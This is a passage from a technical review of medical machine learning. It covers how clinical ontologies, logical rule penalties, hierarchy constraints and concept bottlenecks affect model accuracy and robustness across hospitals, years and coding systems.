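| Second fifth | 7.3% | 13.3% | 17.9% |
| Middle fifth | 18.0% | 24.6% | 26.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 23.7% | 26.7% | 24.9% |
| Most common fifth | 62.4% | 63.9% | 62.7% |

GRAM's main reported gain, ten points, is in the second-rarest fifth of diagnoses. Replacing each code with its parent achieves more than half of that gain, needs no new architecture, and also beats GRAM on the common diagnoses. A control with randomly assigned ancestors showed no such gain.

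The 17.9% also depends on a second use of the hierarchy. Before training, Choi and colleagues add all the ancestors of each visit's codes to that visit, count how often codes and ancestors occur together, and fit the starting vectors to these counts. With random starting vectors, GRAM reaches only 10.2% in that fifth.

The results were similar for 258,555 patients of Sutter Health, a Californian provider. With five guesses, GRAM raised accuracy in the second fifth from 26.9% to 32.4%, but using parent codes alone gave higher accuracy than GRAM in the three most common fifths. The hierarchy and the 283 target groups come from the same classification, which could favour GRAM, although the ICD-9 hierarchy gave similar results.

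The best evidence on small training sets comes from predicting heart failure. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance. With 30% of the training patients, GRAM reached 0.834, slightly above the 0.831 that the ordinary network reached with all of them. When both used the same amount of data, GRAM's advantage was largest (2.8 points) with 20% of the training set and fell to 1.3 points with all of it. Using parent codes alone helped little here, and with the full training set it did worse than the ordinary network.

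Choi and colleagues split the patients at random in all three experiments, so the training and test patients came from the same population. None of these gains is therefore evidence of robustness to domain shift.

### Graph networks, curved space and patient graphs

Later methods change how information travels along the links. G-BERT, which Shang and colleagues introduced in 2019 for recommending medication, uses graph neural networks, in which each node updates its vector from those of its neighbours. According to *Multi-modal Graph Learning over UMLS Knowledge Graphs* (2023), G-BERT applies these networks to two ontologies, one for diseases and one for drugs, and pretrains by reconstructing the codes of a visit. Models that learn only from sequences of visits have to discard patients with only one visit. According to *Enhancing Medication Recommendation with LLM Text Representation* (2024),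 G-BERT was the first in this field to use these patients in pretraining.

Other researchers change the geometry. The number of codes in a tree multiplies at every level, while the area of a flat disc grows only with the square of its radius, so the lower levels get crowded. In hyperbolic space, volume grows exponentially with the radius, and *HiRef* (2025) gives this as the reason why it suits code hierarchies. A common version, the Poincaré ball, puts all points inside a ball of radius 1 and measures distance as

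d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2|u − v|² / ((1 − |u|²)(1 − |v|²))).

Suppose the root of the tree is at the centre and two codes lie 0.9 from it, at right angles to each other. Each code is at a hyperbolic distance of 2.9 from the root, and the two are 5.2 apart, which is 88% of the length of the route through the root. The percentage would be 71% in flat space and is exactly 100% in a tree, where the only path between two branches goes through their common ancestor. The hyperbolic percentage approaches 100% as the codes move outwards.

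*HypEHR* (2026) offers a proof that the American version of ICD-10 can be embedded in hyperbolic space with little distortion. *Self-Supervised Graph Learning with Hyperbolic Embedding for Temporal Health Event Prediction* (2021) also uses hyperbolic space, and has each child code inherit part of its parent's vector while the parent collects information from its children.

Embeddings that accurately reproduce an ontology's tree are not necessarily useful. *Learning Contextual Hierarchical Structure of Medical Concepts with Poincairé Embeddings* (2018) evaluated its embeddings by how well they matched ICD chapters and subchapters, so embeddings would also score higher for reproducing ICD's oddities, such as classifying influenza pneumonia separately.

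*GraphCare* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) builds a separate knowledge graph for each patient, using more than parent-child links. It starts with one small graph per medical concept, drawn partly from UMLS and partly from prompting a language model, which returns facts such as "tuberculosis, may be treated with, antibiotics". It merges nodes and relations with similar wording, then joins the graphs of all the concepts in a patient's record. A graph neural network learns how much weight to give each visit and each node. The weights initially favour more recent visits.

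On MIMIC-III, Jiang and colleagues report average AUROC improvements of 17.6% for predicting death and 6.6% for predicting readmission. On MIMIC-IV, the newer and larger version of the database, the average improvements are 7.9% and 3.8%. These averages cover all the competing methods, so the improvement over the strongest competitor is normally smaller. Medical professionals helped evaluate the language model's facts, but these facts are not an established ontology, and the reported averages do not separate their contribution from that of UMLS.

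### Tokenizers and record models of 2025 and 2026

Record foundation models are pretrained on large collections of health records in the way that language models are pretrained on text, with codes in place of words. Su, Messica and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Medical Code Tokenizer*, replaced the usual scheme of one token per code. Their tokenizer, MedTok, covers 617,490 codes from eight coding systems and works in three steps:

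1. One encoder reads the code's description, and another reads its neighbourhood in a biomedical knowledge graph.
2. The tokenizer forms four vectors, one from the text, one from the graph and two that combine both.
3. It replaces each vector with a weighted sum of the nearest entries in a shared vocabulary, which worked best with 12,000 entries on the MIMIC data.

An ICD code and a SNOMED CT code for the same disease can therefore share tokens.

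Su and colleagues added MedTok to five existing health record models and measured the change in AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms when an outcome is rare. The abstract reports gains of 11.3% on EHRShot, a data set of 6,739 patients with long histories, 4.1% on MIMIC-III and 4.8% on MIMIC-IV, but each figure is for the best task in that data set. Averaged over all tasks, the gains are 5.0 points on EHRShot, 3.3 on MIMIC-III and 2.7 on MIMIC-IV. The 11.3% gain is for predicting death and comes mostly from two of the five models, which gained more than 20 points each, while the others gained 3.5 to 4.7.

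The graph helped most with recommending drugs and predicting new diseases, while the text was essential for predicting readmission on MIMIC-III. Shared tokens should help when a hospital uses a different coding system, but Su and colleagues did not train a model on one data set and test it on another.

Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, use the hierarchy without training anything new. They feed the description of a code and of each of its ancestors to BioBERT, a language model pretrained on biomedical papers, and add up the resulting vectors. For E11.2, type 2 diabetes with kidney complications, the sum runs over five levels from endocrine disease down to the code itself. A variant, SMI-W, weights the levels. Song and colleagues tested these vectors and several older methods on 123,488 MIMIC-IV patients:

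| Method | Uses a hierarchy | Rare drugs found in top 15 guesses | All drugs (AUPRC) | Death within 90 days (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | Yes | 34.5% | 72.0% | 79.1% |
| BioBERT | No | 37.6% | 73.9% | 86.1% |
| G-BERT | Yes | 40.7% | 75.4% | 85.0% |
| SMI | Yes | 41.4% | 75.6% | 87.4% |
| SMI-W | Yes | 44.2% | 77.6% | 88.0% |

The rare drugs are the 98 that occur 10 to 20 times in the data. SMI differs from BioBERT only in using the hierarchy, which adds 3.8 points for rare drugs and 1.3 for deaths. BioBERT also beats GRAM in every column, so pretraining on text helped more here than GRAM's use of the ontology.

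Song and colleagues attribute the gain to noise reduction. They assume that the noise in a code's vector has variance σ²/n, where n is how often the code occurs in the pretraining text. Ancestors occur more often, so averaging over them lowers the noise. This helps to place a rare code in the right family but not to tell it from its siblings. For example, E11.2 and E11.3 (type 2 diabetes with eye complications) share all four ancestors, so subtracting one code's sum from the other's cancels the ancestors and leaves exactly the difference that BioBERT gives without an ontology. Song and colleagues' theorem for pairs of codes does not account for this because it holds the distance in meaning fixed, whereas averaging shrinks the distance between siblings along with the noise.

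### Tests at other hospitals

Few studies test such representations under real distribution shift. Six are relevant, but only one compares the same model with and without a hierarchy on prediction accuracy at other hospitals.

A code hierarchy could plausibly make a model more robust to differences in how hospitals record the same condition. If one hospital usually records kidney complications of diabetes as E11.21 and another as E11.29, a model that treats codes as unrelated has to learn about each separately. Both codes have the parent E11.2, so a model that uses the hierarchy can apply what it learns about one to the other. The hierarchy cannot correct for differences in what a diagnosis implies for the patient, for example because one hospital discharges people earlier.

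Thukral, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*, ran the direct comparison. They built two record models on MIMIC-IV and tested them on eICU, a database from more than 200 American hospitals. In the token version, each diagnosis also carries vectors for the first one, two and three characters of its code. In the graph version, links connect each diagnosis to broader ICD groups and to diagnoses that often occur with it, and a graph network learns the code vectors. The AUROC for readmission, with no hierarchy and with all three levels, was:

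| Version | MIMIC-IV, no hierarchy | MIMIC-IV, hierarchy | eICU, no hierarchy | eICU, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.681 | 0.692 | 0.565 | 0.565 |
| Graph | 0.699 | 0.711 | 0.565 | 0.587 |

Both versions improved by similar amounts at the original hospital, but the graph version improved more consistently elsewhere, where six of its seven combinations of levels were significantly better than no hierarchy. In the token version, only the coarsest level, the first letter of the code, helped on eICU, and only by 0.006. Thukral and colleagues suggest that links between diagnoses vary less between hospitals than sequences of codes do. They did not test this explanation, and the two versions also define their levels differently, which could contribute to the result.

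An AUROC of 0.587 is still close to chance. The test is also easier than moving a finished model to a new hospital, because Thukral and colleagues trained the last layer on eICU's labels. The outcome also changed, from hospital readmission within 30 days to a return to intensive care during the same stay.

Song and colleagues also used eICU, but they measured how much patient vectors differ between hospitals instead of how well a model predicts. For each of the ten largest hospitals, they fitted a statistical model to its patients' vectors and checked how much worse it described the patients of the other nine. The average gap was 50.8 with SMI and 74.1 with BioBERT, and they interpret this as SMI being more robust across sites. The measure does not support that conclusion, because adding shared ancestors makes different codes more alike, and a representation that gave every patient the same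 vector would have no gap but be useless.

### Tests across years and coding systems

Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, studied how well models perform as patient data at Stanford change over time. They pretrained a model to predict a patient's codes for the next day, froze it, and trained a simple classifier on its output for patients admitted from 2009 to 2012. They compared this classifier with logistic regression on counts of codes, and tested both on admissions up to 2021.

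For long hospital stays, the pretrained model's AUROC fell by 1.3% on average in the later years, compared with 4.5% for the count-based model. For admission to intensive care, it fell by 3.3% in 2017–2021, compared with 8.0% for the count-based model. For readmission, the pretrained model's AUROC fell more, by 7.3% compared with 4.4%.

Guo and colleagues' model also uses ontologies, so it cannot be compared with ontology methods as a model that gains robustness from pretraining alone. It extends each code with its parents, so that H61.23 (impacted earwax in both ears) also counts as H61.2 and H61, and it uses the same hierarchies to organise its predictions. Guo and colleagues did not report a version without the hierarchies, so it is unknown how much of the model's stability comes from them. The best available test of pretraining without an ontology is Thukral and colleagues' baseline,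 which scored 0.565 on eICU in both versions. *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (2023), a successor to the Stanford study, looks across hospitals rather than years and examines how a site can adapt a shared record model by continuing its pretraining.

The role of medical grouping is clearer when the record system changes. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) examines a change in MIMIC-III that gave every measurement a new variable name, so a model trained on the old names would find none of its inputs in the new records. Grouping the raw variables into clinical concepts limited the fall in AUROC to 0.06 for predicting death and 0.03 for predicting long stays. The groups restore the model's inputs, and a simple lookup table from old names to new ones might work about as well.

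American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, and no simple table maps the old codes to the new ones. *Spherical Regression under Mismatch Corruption* (2018) cites one ICD-9 code, for unspecified adverse effects of a drug, that maps to more than a hundred ICD-10 codes. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) studied the effect of the switch in insurance claims from patients with coronary artery disease. They trained a model on data up to 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke. Its AUROC declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply between October and December 2015.

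The drop occurred even though Lee and colleagues had converted all the ICD-9 codes with the official mapping and moved every code up the hierarchy by cutting it to its first three characters. Cutting the codes did raise accuracy, because 1,474 short codes are easier to learn than 6,629 full ones. Some of the drop may come from the labels, since diagnosis codes also determine who counts as a heart failure patient.

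Their own remedy, which uses no ontology, gives more weight to earlier patients whose codes resemble those recorded in the first three months after the switch. In predicting heart failure a year ahead, this raised the AUPRC of one recurrent network from 0.578 to 0.596, and the five other networks they tried also improved.

The largest reported benefit when the coding system changes is in a different task, assigning codes to doctors' notes. *Bridging the Version Gap* (2026) states that models trained for one ICD version do not transfer to others. *Ontology-Compiled 2D Clinical State Fields with Bidirectional Diffusion Encoders* (2026) presents a system that transfers to some extent. The system was trained on notes with ICD-9 codes and applied, without retraining, to 13,783 notes with ICD-10 codes. It recovered 29.2% of the correct codes, compared with 3.3% for a baseline that matches notes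 to code descriptions. The two systems also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the ontology.

The system recovered 32.4% of the diagnosis codes but only 8.3% of the procedure codes. ICD-10 procedure codes specify the surgical approach and the device, which the ICD-9 procedure codes in the training data never recorded.

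## Clinical rules as training penalties and output constraints

A model that takes its code vectors from an ontology can still predict viral pneumonia but not pneumonia for the same patient, because its outputs aren't constrained to be consistent. Clinical rules can be added as a penalty in the training loss, which discourages inconsistent predictions, or built into the network's design, which makes them impossible. A logical rule is either true or false, but gradient descent requires a value that changes smoothly with the network's outputs, so the rule must first be translated into a formula that produces such a value.

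### The probability of breaking a rule

Take the rule "pneumonia implies lung opacity", where an opacity is a hazy or white patch on the X-ray. For one X-ray, a network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.8 and opacity a probability of 0.3. If the two outputs are independent, the four combinations have these probabilities:

| | Opacity | No opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.24 | 0.56 (forbidden) |
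| No pneumonia | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The violation is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the permitted combinations add up to 0.44. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define the semantic loss as minus the logarithm of this second number. For any rule over outputs with probabilities p_i, it is

L = −ln Σ_s Π_(i true in s) p_i · Π_(i false in s) (1 − p_i),

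where s runs over all combinations that obey the rule. Here L = −ln 0.44, about 0.82. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a weight times L. Wang and colleagues, whose error bounds for penalties appeared earlier, identify L as the cross-entropy form of the violation.

Lowering the predicted probability of pneumonia from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the semantic loss to 0.33, while raising that of opacity from 0.3 to 0.7 cuts it to 0.27. The rule alone therefore cannot identify which prediction was wrong, and gradient descent changes both. The gradient with respect to the raw scores behind the probabilities is 1.5 times as large for opacity as for pneumonia, but only because 0.3 is further from certainty than 0.8, not because of any radiological knowledge.

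Suppose a training penalty enforces the rule that pneumonia implies an opacity. If an X-ray is labeled "pneumonia", the ordinary loss keeps the pneumonia output high, so the penalty mainly raises the opacity output. If that label is wrong, the penalty spreads the error by training the network to predict an opacity on a clear lung.

The semantic loss also depends on the assumption that the outputs are independent. With outputs of 0.8 and 0.3, the true probability of the forbidden combination could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, depending on how often the two findings occur together. Suppose the network rates a healthy lung and pneumonia with opacity as equally likely, so both outputs are 0.5. Neither possibility breaks the rule, yet the semantic loss is 0.29. The loss reaches zero only when the output for pneumonia is 0 or the output for opacity is 1, so it pushes the network towards confident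 answers.

In their best-known result, Xu and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits with only 100 labelled images. Adding the rule that each image shows exactly one digit raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. Most of this gain came from pushing the network towards confident predictions, since a general penalty on uncertain predictions, with no logical rule, reached 96.3%. When all the training images were labelled, the rule made no difference because the network's predictions already satisfied it almost perfectly.

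Rules matter more when outputs have a complicated structure. In another experiment, a network had to mark the shortest path through a small grid. The semantic loss raised the share of outputs that formed a valid path from 7% to 70%, and the share of entirely correct paths from 5.6% to 28.5%, but the accuracy of individual markings fell from 85.9% to 83.1%. A similar penalty could make a list of radiological findings more consistent while making each finding slightly less reliable.

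Computing the sum over combinations can take a lot of computation, since 14 findings have 16,384 combinations. Xu and colleagues compile the rule once into a circuit of additions and multiplications that quickly computes the loss and its gradients. For some rules, no efficient circuit is known.

### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic avoids the sum by giving each logical connective its own formula. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, recommend these:

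- not a: 1 − a
- a and b: ab
- a or b: a + b − ab
- if a then b: 1 − a + ab

For the pneumonia rule, the last formula gives 1 − 0.8 + 0.24 = 0.44, the same as before. Longer rules can give different results because the fuzzy value depends on how the rule is written. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) gives an extreme case from Łukasiewicz logic, another common system, in which "A or A" is completely true when A has a probability of 0.5. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of their exactly-one rule. One always had the value 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of it, so neither could guide training. With semantic loss, logically equivalent rules always give the same loss.

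There are also several formulas for "if a then b", and they correct the network differently. van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, compared them on handwritten digits, with labels for 1% of the images and rules such as "if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit". The table applies their formulas to the pneumonia example and adds the accuracy on digits, where the network without rules reached 95.0%:

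| Formula | Truth of the pneumonia rule | Pull to lower pneumonia | Pull to raise opacity | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 97.0% |
| Reichenbach (used above) | 0.44 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 96.9% |
| Kleene-Dienes | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 96.1% |
| Goguen | 0.38 | 0.47 | 1.25 | 94.0% |
| Gödel | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 90.6% |

Two of the five formulas made the network perform worse than it did with no rules. The Gödel formula differs from Łukasiewicz only in never lowering the "if" side, and this difference lowered performance by more than six points. Kleene-Dienes behaves like Gödel in this example, but when opacity falls below 0.2, it lowers the pneumonia prediction instead. A smoothed version of the Reichenbach formula did best, at 97.3%.

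With the plain Reichenbach formula, 92% of the total gradient fell on the "if" side of the rule, and nearly all of that was in the right direction. Van Krieken and colleagues explain this with the rule "all ravens are black". Most things are neither black nor ravens, so a network that reports a raven that is not black is more likely to be wrong about the raven than about the colour. Similarly, where few people have pneumonia, lowering the pneumonia output is usually right. When it is wrong, though, the network misses a sick patient, and its overall accuracy barely drops.

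A rule also has to hold for all patients, so its truth values need combining. Badreddine and colleagues use

1 − (average of (1 − t_i)^p)^(1/p),

where t_i is the rule's truth for patient i. For three patients with values of 1, 1 and 0.44, the result is 0.81 with p = 1 and 0.68 with p = 2. As p grows, it approaches the worst value, 0.44. A large p therefore concentrates training on the patients who fit the rule least. Some of those will be genuine exceptions, since early pneumonia can be invisible on an X-ray.

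### Rules with trainable weights

Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, build the rule into the network by turning each connective into a neuron. For two inputs x and y, an AND neuron outputs

β − w₁(1 − x) − w₂(1 − y),

cut off at 0 and 1. With β and both weights at 1, inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7. Training adjusts β and the weights, so some conditions can count for more than others. Extra constraints keep the neuron close to a logical AND, with a high output when all inputs are high and a low one when any input is low.

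Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Diagnosis Prediction through Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, used such neurons to predict diabetes in 768 Pima women, a Native American population with a high rate of the disease. Their best model predicts diabetes if one of two conditions holds:

- the family-history score and age are both high, or
- glucose, insulin, body mass index, skin-fold thickness, blood pressure and number of pregnancies are all high.

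The model learns what counts as "high" for each measurement. Its AUROC was 0.846, compared with 0.834 for a random forest, the best conventional model. Lu and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the women to training and 20% to testing, and did not test the model on any other population.

The comparison is weak even for this population. The test set had only 154 women, 55 of them with diabetes, so the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.036, three times the difference between the two models. The AUROC of 0.846 also comes from the best of five rule structures, the worst of which found only 2 of the 55 women with diabetes.

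The models may not have been tested on the same patients. The logical model's accuracy of 80.52% matches 124 correct predictions out of 154. The random forest's 76.95% doesn't match any whole number out of 154, but it does match 591 out of 768, which would fit cross-validation over the whole data set.

The learned thresholds also changed what the rules mean. The glucose threshold was often below the median, so more than half the women had "high" glucose. Lu and colleagues suggest that low thresholds make up for requiring many conditions at once. That may help accuracy, but a doctor who reads "high glucose" in the rule will take it to mean something else. Some glucose, blood pressure and body mass index values in this data set are also zero, which is impossible in a living patient and presumably means the measurement is missing. The rule treats these zeros as low values, so a hospital that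 records missing measurements differently would get different predictions.

### A teacher that applies the rule

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, train a network to imitate a corrected copy of itself. They call the network the student and the corrected copy the teacher. If the student gives answer y a probability of p(y), the teacher gives it a probability proportional to

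p(y) · exp(−Cλ(1 − r(y))),

where r(y) is the truth of the rule under that answer, λ is the confidence in the rule, and C sets the overall strength. The student then trains on a mixture of the recorded labels and the teacher's answers. The teacher starts with little influence, because early in training it is only a corrected version of a poor network.

Hu and colleagues used C = 6 and λ = 1. In the pneumonia example, these values shrink the probability of the forbidden combination by a factor of about 400 before rescaling. After rescaling, the teacher's probabilities are 0.55 for pneumonia and 0.68 for opacity. For a rule that is strictly true or false, this is the same correction that Wang and colleagues analysed, with μ = 6. Like the semantic loss, it adjusts both predictions without any evidence about which one was wrong.

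The main experiment classified film reviews using the rule that in a sentence of the form "A but B", part B decides whether the review is positive. Accuracy rose from 87.2% to 88.8% for the student and 89.3% for the teacher. This suggested that a network could learn a rule during training and then work without it, which would be convenient for a hospital.

Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, repeated the experiment with 100 random starting points and averaged the results:

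| Use of the rule | All sentences | Sentences with "A but B" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 80.3% |
| Training only | 88.0% | 82.2% |
| Prediction only | 88.7% | 89.6% |
| Both | 88.8% | 89.1% |

Nearly all of the gain came from applying the rule at prediction time. The original result was also partly luck. When Krishna and colleagues trained the network without the rule on whole sentences only, its accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 87.2% depending on its random starting weights. Medical studies that report a single run on a small test set have the same problem.

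Better pretraining made the rule almost unnecessary. When Krishna and colleagues represented the words with ELMo, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, accuracy without the rule rose from 86.0% to 88.9%. Correcting the output to follow the rule then added less than 0.1 points. A clinical rule that improves a small network trained from scratch may likewise add nothing to a large pretrained one.

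### Outputs that cannot contradict the hierarchy

A network trained with a penalty for breaking a rule can obey the rule on nearly all training images and still break it on images from a new hospital's unfamiliar scanner. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) adds a final layer that makes violations of an "is a" hierarchy impossible. The layer replaces the probability of each class with the highest probability among that class and all its subclasses. If the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to viral pneumonia and 0.4 to pneumonia, the layer raises pneumonia to 0.6. This keeps predictions consistent with the hierarchy for any image from any hospital, but the predictions can still be wrong.

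"Pneumonia implies lung opacity" has the same logical form, so if a model scored pneumonia at 0.8 and opacity at 0.3, the layer would raise opacity to 0.8. A program could also enforce the rule by taking the minimum of the two scores, which would lower pneumonia to 0.3. Both results obey the rule, but with a cut-off of 0.5, only the first classifies the patient as having pneumonia. The designer of a hard constraint therefore chooses in advance, for every patient, which prediction to change.

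The layer also requires a different training loss. Suppose a patient has bacterial pneumonia, and the network gives viral pneumonia 0.3 and pneumonia 0.1. The layer outputs 0.3 for both. Ordinary training would raise the viral output, because pneumonia is present and the layer takes its probability from the viral output. In Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's loss, a subclass's output counts toward its parent's only if the patient has the subclass. Training then lowers the viral output and raises the network's own output for pneumonia. The problem gets worse in deep hierarchies. With ten correct ancestors above a wrong subclass, ordinary training lowers the subclass's probability only if it is above 0.91.

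Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz report better results than earlier methods on 20 standard data sets. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) stresses that the layer must be trained together with the network, not added afterwards as a correction. According to *GHiML* (2026), a study of seabed photographs, their method is still the predominant one for hierarchical labels with constraints.

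Recent chest X-ray systems often use training penalties. *Clinically-Grounded Hierarchical Classification for Consistent Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2026) arranges findings in three levels, starting from nine broad regions of the chest, and penalises contradictions between parent and child findings. *Clinically-Inspired Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification of Chest X-rays with a Penalty-Based Loss Function* (2025) takes a similar approach. *Taxlifier* (2026) puts a disease taxonomy into either the loss or the raw scores, and reports higher accuracy on three public datasets, CheXpert, PadChest and NIH.

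A method that works on several datasets is not tied to any one of them, but a model trained with it on one dataset may still fail on another. There is little reason to expect parent-child rules to help much with such transfer, since they do not stop a network from relying on a scanner tag.

### Risk that only goes up

Some medical knowledge is about whether risk rises or falls with a measurement. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, higher blood lactate means greater danger. A model is monotonic in lactate if raising lactate while keeping every other input fixed never lowers the predicted risk. Designers can guarantee this by allowing no negative weights on any path from lactate to the output and using only activation functions that never decrease. A softer method penalises the model wherever its risk curve slopes downwards, but it checks the slope only for inputs close to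 those of the training patients.

Body temperature and the number of white blood cells need different treatment, since both unusually high and unusually low values can indicate sepsis.

An example from the 1990s shows why such constraints are attractive. Researchers predicting deaths from pneumonia found that a model had learned to treat asthma as protective. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment improved their chances. Using this pattern to decide who could go home would have been dangerous.

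A monotonic constraint would have stopped the model from treating asthma as protective, but the model still could not have learned how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. Suppose one patient in ten has asthma, and 5% of these patients die, compared with 11% of the others. If the model may not assign a lower risk to patients with asthma, its best fit to these data gives both groups the same risk, 10.4%.

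The constraint also makes the model fit the original hospital's data less well, because asthma patients there die less often. The constraint would help at a hospital that gives these patients no special treatment.

### Anatomical constraints

In segmentation, a network assigns every pixel of a scan to a structure. On a typical cross-section of the heart, the muscle of the left ventricle forms a closed ring around the blood-filled cavity, so no cavity pixel should touch the background. For two neighbouring pixels, the violation is the probability that one is cavity times the probability that the other is background, the same kind of product as in the pneumonia example. The total violation is the sum of these products over all pairs of neighbours.

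A rule about neighbours cannot express some constraints on a shape, such as that there should be only one ring. In 2018, Ozan Oktay and colleagues at Imperial College London therefore trained a network to learn typical shapes by compressing expert-drawn outlines into short lists of numbers. They then penalised the segmentation network when the numbers for its outline differed from those for the expert's. Nathan Painchaud and colleagues later enforced anatomy at prediction time by replacing anatomically impossible outlines with similar valid ones.

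These constraints relate more directly to the image than a disease hierarchy does, because they limit where structures can be. They should help when a new scanner adds noise that produces holes or stray patches. They help less when the whole outline shifts or shrinks, since a ring of the wrong size can still satisfy a rule that requires a ring. Researchers therefore have to compare the model's outlines on images from a new scanner with expert outlines of the same images, as well as count how many are anatomically possible.

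Anatomical rules can also be false. Near the base of a healthy heart, the muscle does not always form a closed ring in cross-section, and some patients are born with a hole in the wall between the ventricles. A training penalty still leaves the network some room to output such gaps, whereas a hard constraint would force the output to close them.

### Broken rules as a warning

A hospital can monitor violations continuously because measuring them requires no diagnoses. A sudden rise may mean that the images differ from the training data. In the earlier two-hospital example, the predictions of the network that relied on the scanner tag did not match the lesion for 14% of patients at hospital A and 86% at hospital B. If a lesion detector worked at both hospitals, hospital B could have noticed the problem before harming anyone.

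Logical Neural Networks have a built-in version of this check. Each statement has a lower and an upper bound on its truth. Suppose the evidence puts pneumonia at 0.8 or more and opacity at 0.3 or less. If the rule is fully true, it raises the lower bound for opacity to 0.8, which is above the upper bound. Riegel and colleagues treat this as a contradiction and penalise it in the training loss.

In 2020, Stefano Melacci and colleagues altered everyday photographs to fool a classifier, then tested a filter that rejected images whose predicted labels broke the rules by contradicting each other. The filter worked best when the simulated attacker did not know the rules. Deliberate attacks differ from a change of scanner, so the result gives only indirect support for using such a filter in a hospital.

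Contradictory scores, such as a high score for pneumonia and a low one for opacity, can serve as a warning only if the model is able to produce them. A layer that enforces the hierarchy removes every contradiction, so a monitoring program has to read the scores before they reach that layer. A training penalty can also weaken the warning, because the network may learn to derive its opacity score from its pneumonia score. If a scanner tag raises both scores together, they don't contradict each other and there is no warning.

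## Predicting through clinically named concepts

A network trained with a penalty can still use the scanner tag, as long as its outputs satisfy the rule. A concept bottleneck is meant to prevent this by computing the diagnosis only from predicted findings, like the lesion-only learner in the two-hospital example.

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name "concept bottleneck model" in 2020. The model computes ŷ = f(G(x)), where G turns the image features x into one score per concept, and f turns the scores into a diagnosis. Usually f is a linear layer, so a doctor can see from its weights how much each finding counts.

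Suppose a model distinguishes pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) from atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) using two concepts. It scores "blunted angle between ribs and diaphragm" at 0.9 and "loss of lung volume" at 0.2. The concepts have weights of +3 and −4, where positive weights favour effusion, so the weighted sum is 1.9, which corresponds to an 87% probability of effusion. A radiologist who sees that the angle is sharp can set the first score to 0, which lowers the probability to 31%. Researchers call this correction an intervention.

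### How KnoBo turns PubMed into a classifier

In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) introduced knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks (KnoBo), a method that builds a bottleneck from medical literature, and tested it on twenty data sets.

They motivate their method with an experiment in which they froze a randomly initialised vision transformer, a common type of image network, and trained only a linear classifier on its output. On everyday photographs this reached 30.7% accuracy, compared with 16.0% for a linear classifier on raw pixels. On X-rays raw pixels did better (53.2% to 50.6%), and on skin images the two were level. Yang and colleagues conclude that the architecture has a useful built-in bias for photographs but none for medical images. That may be so, but the networks in their main experiments were all pretrained on tens or hundreds of thousands of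 medical images, and the result for an untrained network is weak evidence about pretrained ones.

KnoBo is built in three steps:

1. The disease names serve as the first search queries. For each query, a search program fetches ten matching documents from 5.5 million PubMed articles, and GPT-4 turns them into yes-or-no questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" A question must be answerable from the image and must not name the disease. Each new question then becomes a query itself, until there are about 200.
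2. For each question, a smaller language model reads 2,000 radiology reports and notes whether the answer is yes. The matching X-rays and these answers train a logistic regression on features from a frozen image encoder. Yang and colleagues keep the 150 concepts that these classifiers recognise best. The skin images had no reports, so GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote descriptions of 56,590 of them.
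3. A linear layer learns to diagnose from the 150 scores.

A language model also states in advance, for every pair of diagnosis y and concept c, whether the concept should count for the diagnosis (s_yc = +1) or against it (s_yc = −1). The prior loss pulls the weights w_yc of the last layer towards these signs:

L_prior = (1 / (N · N_C)) · Σ |tanh(w_yc) − s_yc|,

where N is the number of diagnoses and N_C the number of concepts. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy plus L_prior.

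Tanh squeezes every weight into the range from −1 to 1. If the expected sign is +1, a weight of 0.5 ends up 0.54 away from it and a weight of −0.5 ends up 1.46 away. With two diagnoses and 150 concepts, the average covers 300 weights, so moving one weight from full agreement with its expected sign to full disagreement adds less than 0.007 to the loss. The penalty can therefore shape the layer as a whole but can hardly stop the model from relying on a single concept that happens to track the confounder. It also can't treat a concept as irrelevant, because every concept must count for or against every diagnosis.

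The concept classifiers learn from different images than the last layer does. A confounder in the diagnostic training set can therefore change how the last layer weighs the concept scores, but not what those scores respond to. Training both parts together on one confounded data set removes this protection.

### Ten reversed confounders

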